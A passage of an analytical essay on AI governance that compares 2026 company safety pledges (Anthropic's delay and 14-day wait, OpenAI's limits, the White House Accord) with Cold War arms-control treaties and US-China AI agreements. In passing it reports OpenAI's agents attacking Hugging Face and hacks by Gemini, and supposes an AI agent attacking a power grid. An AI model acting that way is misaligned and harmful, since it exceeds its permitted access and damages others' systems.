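These deadlines make the accord much easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. The last item is worded more softly than the rest, saying only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January. A company whose committee meets in March would not clearly have broken its word.

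Nobody can yet judge compliance, since none of the deadlines had passed by 4 December. The accord will also require more work from some signatories than from others. Anthropic already had METR in its offices when the companies set the dates, so it may have little left to do. A company that has relied mainly on its own testing will have to hire outsiders and show them how its controls work. The accord may therefore be useful for raising standards, especially at companies that had done little voluntarily, even though it doesn't slow anyone down.

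### Anthropic's delay

In his November essay, Amodei presented Anthropic's six-week delay as one of several voluntary steps towards the law he wants. A month earlier, in listing documents published on 26 October, the company had told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to strengthen its protection against theft. Tech Trenches infers that the two delays are the same, which is very likely because their purposes and dates match.

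If so, the public promise of 30 November did not cause the delay. Anthropic had already decided on the delay and told investors, and in November it mainly added a promise to extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. The earlier disclosure makes the delay more believable, as Tech Trenches concedes, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the length of the delay still depends on the company's word.

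The stated reasons for the delay were security and alignment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused it. Better security partly serves a company's commercial interests, because anyone who steals a model's weights gets the product without paying for the research. A purely profit-seeking company might have chosen some delay for that reason alone. The alignment work is better evidence of restraint, since much of its benefit goes to people who don't own shares in Anthropic.

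Anthropic also gave up some of its research capacity. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and Mathur reports that it is now moving more than 100 others. A hundred people is about 2% of its roughly 5,300 employees, but those now moving include some of its senior technical leaders.

The financial cost of a delay is harder to estimate, but Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old, so a late model can be expensive. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before. If new models produced all of that $5.2 billion increase, and a six-week delay pushed all of it back, Anthropic's revenue would be about $2.4 billion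 lower per quarter while it was growing at that rate. This estimate leaves out any customers who moved to a rival and never returned.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise suggests that investors saw a six-week delay as a minor setback. It can't show that restraint is profitable, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, as Tech Trenches points out, and investors had known about a delay for five weeks.

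Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic could still learn from the model before releasing it, but losing four months of sales of its best model was a substantial cost. The hold began in the same month that Anthropic dropped the Responsible Scaling Policy's promise to pause. The company's judgement about one dangerous model seems to have restrained it more than its written policy did.

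### The 14-day wait

The 14-day wait is a clearer promise than the delay, because it applies to future models. It covers research that makes later models more capable but exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Anthropic decides which research is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company has not said that anyone will check whether it observes the wait or publicly log which projects used the new model.

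Waiting slows research only modestly for now, because researchers can keep using the previous model. A 14-day wait sets the company back a little over two days if the new model would make research 20% faster than its predecessor does, and seven days if it would double the speed. With a 20% gain, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would set a company back 10 to 15 days.

The promise will become harder to keep as AI does more of the research, and that may already be happening. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and it attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily test the estimate.

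Anthropic's listing documents are another reason to doubt that the wait will last. On Zvi's reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. He also concludes that, apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic will not pace the frontier unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic may have understated how much it would give up for safety in the prospectus, which has to emphasise risks to investors, and overstated it in the November essay, which was for a public that wanted reassurance. The two documents are still hard to reconcile unless Anthropic sees its delay as security work rather than pacing.

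Anthropic has made two other concessions that could set it back more than the wait. It has delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the release pause will last until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse. Delaying internal use directly affects the speed of research, which a release pause doesn't. But Anthropic gave no end date for either measure, so there is no point at which someone could say it had broken its commitment.

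### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published its proposal for capability limits on the same day as Amodei's essay. OpenAI left the first limit blank and didn't offer to stop at any limit unilaterally, so the proposal contains very few commitments that the company could break. NDTV Profit reports that Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

OpenAI published its perplexity scores, although it regards them as commercially sensitive and they could help rivals judge how far ahead it is. It went first, without asking other developers to do the same. It also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called this a commitment that every frontier lab should be willing to make. A developer could make that commitment without changing anything it does, because it would decide for itself whether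 people were still in control.

### What rivals matched

The table summarizes the record. Although OpenAI's September pause was an action rather than a promise, the table includes it because it was one of the biggest sacrifices any company made.

| Promise or action | Cost to the company | Outside check | Outcome by 4 December 2026 | Did rivals match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Low | Researchers scored public disclosures | Average score of 53% in 2025 | Sixteen companies joined |
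| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Low to publish, possibly high to obey | Outside groups and politicians | Many met the deadline, some missed it | Same terms for all signatories |
| Embedded evaluators | Staff time and risk to secrets | The evaluators' own reports | Under way, with less access than promised, according to thezvi | OpenAI did |
| OpenAI's September pause | "Real", but no figure given | None announced | GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Anthropic released a new model that week |
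| White House Accord | Low to moderate | Auditors that each company picks | First deadline is 31 December | Same terms for six companies |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | None announced | Due to last until January | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Probably a few days per model | None announced | Too early to judge | No |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Publication of sensitive scores | None yet | No limit set | Microsoft published a comparable score |

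Rivals matched promises to test, report and admit outsiders, but not promises that would slow them down. Gan's model would predict this, since a lab's chance at the prize falls if it waits while its rivals continue, but not if it admits an auditor.

Google is the most important case, because Demis Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. According to Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei's plan, Google later released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, the last called Neon. That count needs some caution, because it depends on whether one counts announcements, limited trials or general releases. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) dates the first announcement to 30 September, and Zvi described Argon as still in an evaluation period after Anthropic's filing in late October.

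Even if the count is right, it doesn't show that Google sped up after the essay. A model that reaches customers in October has usually been in training for months, so Google probably started training these models before anyone called for a slower pace. Their release on schedule does show that the endorsement did not lead Google to hold back finished products. Only Google, or an evaluator inside it, could confirm whether the endorsement has slowed the training of the next generation.

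In September, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord and called it a significant positive step. The two positions are consistent because the accord makes each company responsible for its own technology and lets it set its own pace.

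The events of 2026 partly support Zuckerberg's view. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all delayed work on their own models when they saw a problem, without needing an agreement. But most of those problems would have hurt the company itself, through lawsuits, theft or lost customers. A company acting alone has much less reason to wait when the harm would fall mainly on everyone else, as in Gan's model.

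Anthropic will provide a better test in January. If its security and alignment work is unfinished by then and Google or OpenAI has just released a stronger model, Anthropic will lose much more by extending the delay than it did by delaying in November. If it extends the delay anyway, that would be the strongest evidence so far that a public promise can restrain a company.

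## Whether states have kept commitments to hold back

Governments have been promising to limit dangerous technologies for much longer than AI companies have. Some kept promises made only in speeches, and one secretly broke a treaty it had helped write. Four arms-control cases, two informal and two based on treaties, give some idea of why states keep some commitments and break others.

### A pause in nuclear testing

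In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests, while the United States and Britain were about to begin theirs. They tested through the summer and then offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would begin in Geneva. The Soviet Union resumed testing before that date and set off two more bombs in the first days of November. After that, all three countries stopped testing for almost 34 months.

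No treaty required the United States or the Soviet Union to refrain from nuclear testing. President Eisenhower let the American promise not to test lapse at the end of 1959, promising only to give notice before any new test. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised not to test unless the West did so first. France had promised nothing and tested its first bomb in February 1960, which allowed Soviet leaders to complain that an American ally was still testing.

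A nuclear explosion in the air was almost impossible to hide, because other countries could collect the radioactive debris. A small underground explosion was much easier to hide, because it was hard to tell from an earthquake. In 1958, experts from both sides proposed a network of about 170 monitoring posts on land, but governments never built it. Nobody had a reliable way to detect that a country was preparing to test.

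On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing and carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months. One of them, at about 50 megatons, is still the largest human-made explosion. The United States was ready to test underground within two weeks but didn't test in the atmosphere again until the following April. By preparing while the pause was still in force, the Soviet Union gained a head start of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing.

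A pause in AI training could end the same way. A developer could collect the data and chips for a large training run while inspectors confirmed that none was under way, then start the run the day it left the agreement.

### Cuts by announcement

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, which comprised about 2,150 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. The bombers came off alert the next day. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days after Bush's speech, and Boris Yeltsin extended them for Russia in January 1992. These promises became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

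By mid-1992, the United States had brought home the weapons covered by Bush's promise from overseas bases and ships, and Russia had collected the Soviet short-range warheads from the other former Soviet republics. Neither side could inspect the other. Outside estimates of the Soviet short-range stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 weapons to more than 20,000, so nobody could work out how many should be left. American officials complained in 2004 that Russia hadn't fully carried out its promise on ground-force weapons, while Russia maintained that it was nearly finished.

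Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union gave up much that it still wanted. The Soviet Union was breaking apart after a failed coup in August 1991, and both governments wanted the Soviet warheads under one secure command. The American nuclear shells in West Germany could reach little beyond Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, which were no longer enemies. Bush could therefore go first without much risk, which a developer in a close race can't do.

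### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins except for peaceful purposes, such as producing vaccines. It does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

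The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, partly through a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, 17 years after the convention took effect.

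Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later spent more than six years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American defence laboratories and drug companies. Coe and Vaynman identified this conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets.

The Sverdlovsk leak also points to a weakness in pledges to report accidents. A government has the strongest reason to hide an accident when reporting it would reveal that the government had broken a promise.

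### A treaty with inspectors at the gate

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, after six years of negotiations. They agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet.

Each side could send inspectors at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Each also kept up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories, where they could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified.

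According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile some years later. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, and Russia denied it. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and 16 days later tested a missile of the kind the treaty had prohibited. Continued inspections might not have prevented the Russian tests, because the permanent inspectors had watched a different factory from the one that made the cruise missile. American intelligence found the missile, but the United States failed to persuade Russia to give it up over the next five years.

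The treaty had also become less useful to both countries, because it didn't bind anyone else. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that the treaty would have banned about 95% of China's land-based missile force if China had been a member.

### What separated the promises that held

| Case | Form | What others could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Public statements | Explosions in the air, but few small ones underground | Almost 34 months, then a sudden Soviet return to testing |
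| Presidential initiatives, 1991 | Matching announcements | Some withdrawals, but not the destruction of warheads | Large cuts within a year, with a dispute about the rest |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Treaty | Very little | Large secret Soviet violation, though the treaty is still in force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Treaty | Missiles, launchers and one factory on each side | 2,692 missiles destroyed, then an alleged breach and withdrawal after 31 years |

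The legal form of a commitment was a poor predictor of its results in these cases. Two sets of speeches in 1991 probably led to the removal of more warheads than the INF Treaty did, while the Soviet Union violated a binding convention from the start. But the INF Treaty made inspections possible, because neither party would have let foreign inspectors into its missile bases without detailed written rules.

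The ability to detect breaches seems to have prevented secret cheating but not open withdrawal. No party to the testing moratorium could have hidden a large atmospheric test, and when the Soviet Union wanted to conduct one, it ended the moratorium. When breaches were hard to detect, compliance depended on whether the parties wanted the weapons. In 1991 they wanted to get rid of them, but Soviet leaders in the 1970s wanted biological weapons and thought nobody would find out.

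Two of the promises failed after the parties' interests had changed, which is also when states tend to break alliances. An AI agreement therefore needs monitoring to catch a party that stays in and cheats, and a slow withdrawal process to limit the damage if a party leaves.

Four cases can't establish any of this firmly. Even if form, visibility and interest each have only two values, there are eight combinations, and four cases can cover at most half. The three factors also influence one another. Governments that intend to comply are more willing to accept inspectors, so the INF Treaty might have held for years without inspections. All four cases also involve Washington and Moscow, when those two countries held nearly all the relevant weapons.

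Secret breaches also bias the record. Suppose governments secretly violate five of ten uninspected treaties, and each violation has a 40% chance of ever being discovered. On average, historians would find two violations and conclude that governments had kept 80% of the treaties, when they had kept only half. In 1988, for example, the Biological Weapons Convention looked far more successful than it was.

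### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, have made several commitments to each other about AI since 2024. The clearest concerns nuclear weapons. After President Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary echoed the point, though it wasn't clear whether further talks would follow.

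Neither leader gave up much, since few presidents would want software to decide whether to start a nuclear war. The promise could still matter for a country that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating the decision to launch, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. But the statement includes no way for either country to check the other's command system.

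In May 2026, Presidents Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* They announced the dialogue again at their Washington summit in September and added a communication channel for incidents. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported an understanding about military decisions.

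The official accounts of these meetings agree in some places and differ in others:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Makes the same point |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, next due by November, and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, next due in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
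| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People must be involved in any military decision that AI makes (Bessent) | The two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Xi) |

The September texts match closely except for the name of the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports the White House's announcement that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless in a dialogue but could matter in a treaty, because a limit on "super intelligence" might not cover any existing model, while a limit on "AI" could cover a spam filter.

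### What the dialogue and the incident channel cover

Bessent described the dialogue in prepared remarks on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He wanted the talks to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

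Shared testing methods could eventually support a limit on what both countries build, because they would need the same measurements to enforce it. With shared methods alone, each country is still free to build whatever it likes, provided it tests the result. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

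The incident channel is a pledge to share information, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Under that test, Washington might have reported the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, or it might have treated the attack as a matter between two American companies.

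A government can also pass on only what it knows. Unless Google told Washington about Gemini's May hacks before disclosing them publicly in September, Washington couldn't have warned Beijing before then. A working channel therefore depends on domestic laws that make developers report quickly, such as the 72-hour rule that takes effect in New York in January.

The incident channel is usually compared to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The two sides used the hotline during the 1967 war in the Middle East to explain what their navies were doing, though it didn't limit any weapons. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months after creating it, but the hotline probably didn't cause the ban, since fear after the missile crisis led to both. The incident channel could still be useful if an AI agent from one country attacked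 the other's power grid and leaders had an hour to decide whether the attack was deliberate.

### The understanding about military decisions

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in AI's military decisions. He added that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The agreement he described covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement, but the evidence for it is weaker, since VOA reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

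Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a joint declaration in Shenzhen that repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". It promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin acknowledged nobody would have to comply with the declaration. Trump separately said he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good.

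Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His statement is compatible with Bessent's account but much less specific. If China later let AI choose targets in a war, its officials could say they had never agreed to a rule about individual military decisions.

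The word "involved" is also weak, because it would certainly cover an officer who approved 120 software-recommended strikes an hour, with 30 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI or how capable that AI can become. The 2024 statement and the Shenzhen understanding restrict how armed forces use AI, and the dialogue and channel commit the two governments to talk. Either country could train a far more capable model and immediately use it to design the next one without breaking any of these commitments.

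### Both governments want to keep going

Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. That month he called concerns about AI a "hoax". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he conceded that it needed watching.

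Bessent had told Congress in September that the administration was aiming for "the optimal growth rate", according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He thought the United States had to stay ahead in the race, and he saw no conflict between that and the Shenzhen understanding that people must make major military decisions.

Trump's language softened slightly in the autumn. After Shenzhen he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). A limit strict enough to slow frontier training would probably lower the value of American technology companies by that much, so his condition leaves room for little beyond testing rules.

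China's opposition to slowing down is less explicit. Xi asks for human control in nearly every statement about AI, but he also wants the United States and China to develop it and has not proposed a slower pace. At the White House, he said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. China objects when others try to slow it down. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips remotely, and two Chinese ministries protested.

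In September the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has let Nvidia sell some fairly advanced chips to China. If they are right, the two countries may be closer to an assurance game than their speeches suggest, and American talk of a race could push China into one. But China might be racing quietly, in which case its public statements would look much the same.

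### Britain's call for a global agreement

The most ambitious proposal from a major government came from Britain. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always retain control over AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for an international agreement:

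- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and that it stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham worried about recursive self-improvement, which he called a tipping point, but none of the four guardrails sets a maximum speed. The first could slow development if governments read it strictly, because a developer that couldn't tell when its model was going wrong would have to stop. If governments read it loosely, every current developer could claim to comply already.

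Britain wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Even if everyone signs on time, the compact is a year away, and in Gan's baseline the whole takeoff lasts only 18 months if three labs race.

The G20 also works by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding. The United States and China are both members, so each can block any wording it dislikes. Stan reports that Washington has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

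Britain can contribute expertise in testing, which a later agreement would need. Its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of the American equivalent, which receives around $10 million a year. Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries, and the institute is due to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in Britain, so British law could apply directly to one frontier developer, although the American parent company could move the work elsewhere.

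### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Software is much easier to hide than a missile. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could stand at a factory gate and look for anything long enough to be a missile. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A country could destroy every copy that inspectors knew about and hide another. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which might leave inspectors with nothing to count.

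Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments owned the weapons in all four historical cases. Bush could take American bombers off alert with one order, but Trump has no such authority over Anthropic's training runs, so a president who promised China a slowdown would probably need Congress's help to deliver it. Company control does make monitoring easier, because developers sell their models, publish research and, in Anthropic's case, file reports with a stock exchange. Outsiders therefore know far more about them than they knew about Biopreparat.

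AI also has civilian value. The 2,692 missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty had no civilian use, but a limit on frontier models could delay new medicines and cost companies hundreds of billions of dollars. Dangerous uses of AI would also be hard to separate from civilian ones. Biological research has the same problem, which is why the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans purposes rather than equipment, and why Soviet weapons laboratories could pass as drug companies. A rule that allowed powerful AI for science but not for dominance would have the same weakness.

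Even countries that fear a technology may refuse to freeze it while they are behind. China rejects three-way cuts in nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. American estimates in 2023 put it at about 500 warheads, while the other two countries each had more than 1,700 deployed. A freeze on AI would similarly preserve an American lead of six or seven months. China might accept that more easily than a permanent disadvantage in warheads, since the gap is small, but it would probably want something in return, such as access to chips.

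### Chips as the missiles of AI

Supporters of an agreement reply that inspectors should look for hardware instead of software. Advanced chips are scarce, a large share of them come from Taiwan, and a large data centre is easier to find than a mobile missile launcher. Inspectors could count the chips and watch the buildings, much as INF inspectors watched a factory. MIRI's draft treaty relies on this approach.

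The reply is strong for new frontier models. In this respect, AI looks more like nuclear energy than biology, where a dangerous laboratory can fit in an ordinary building. International inspectors already monitor enriched uranium in countries that use it for electricity, so a technology can have great civilian value and still be open to inspection. The reply is much weaker for existing models, because running a stolen or hidden copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

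Most of the relevant chips come from a few factories that the two governments can monitor, and how long that lasts depends on China's chip industry. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China was ordering few of the American chips it could legally buy, because it was trying to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind. If so, the two governments have some years before this changes. Every Chinese factory that opens without inspectors will make a later count of chips less reliable, just as later counts of Soviet warheads were less reliable because nobody had counted them before 1991.

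The United States is using the scarcity of chips to stay ahead rather than to obtain a mutual limit. The rules of 16 November restrict Chinese developers' access to advanced chips but let American developers buy as many as they can afford. China therefore has a strong reason to become self-sufficient in chips, and there is no American restraint for it to match.

Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other agreements fail, because it would help whichever country built superintelligence first to control it. Both governments could support such research without slowing down. They would still need to choose carefully what to share, because methods that make models more reliable can also make them more useful, and each country would worry about helping the other catch up.
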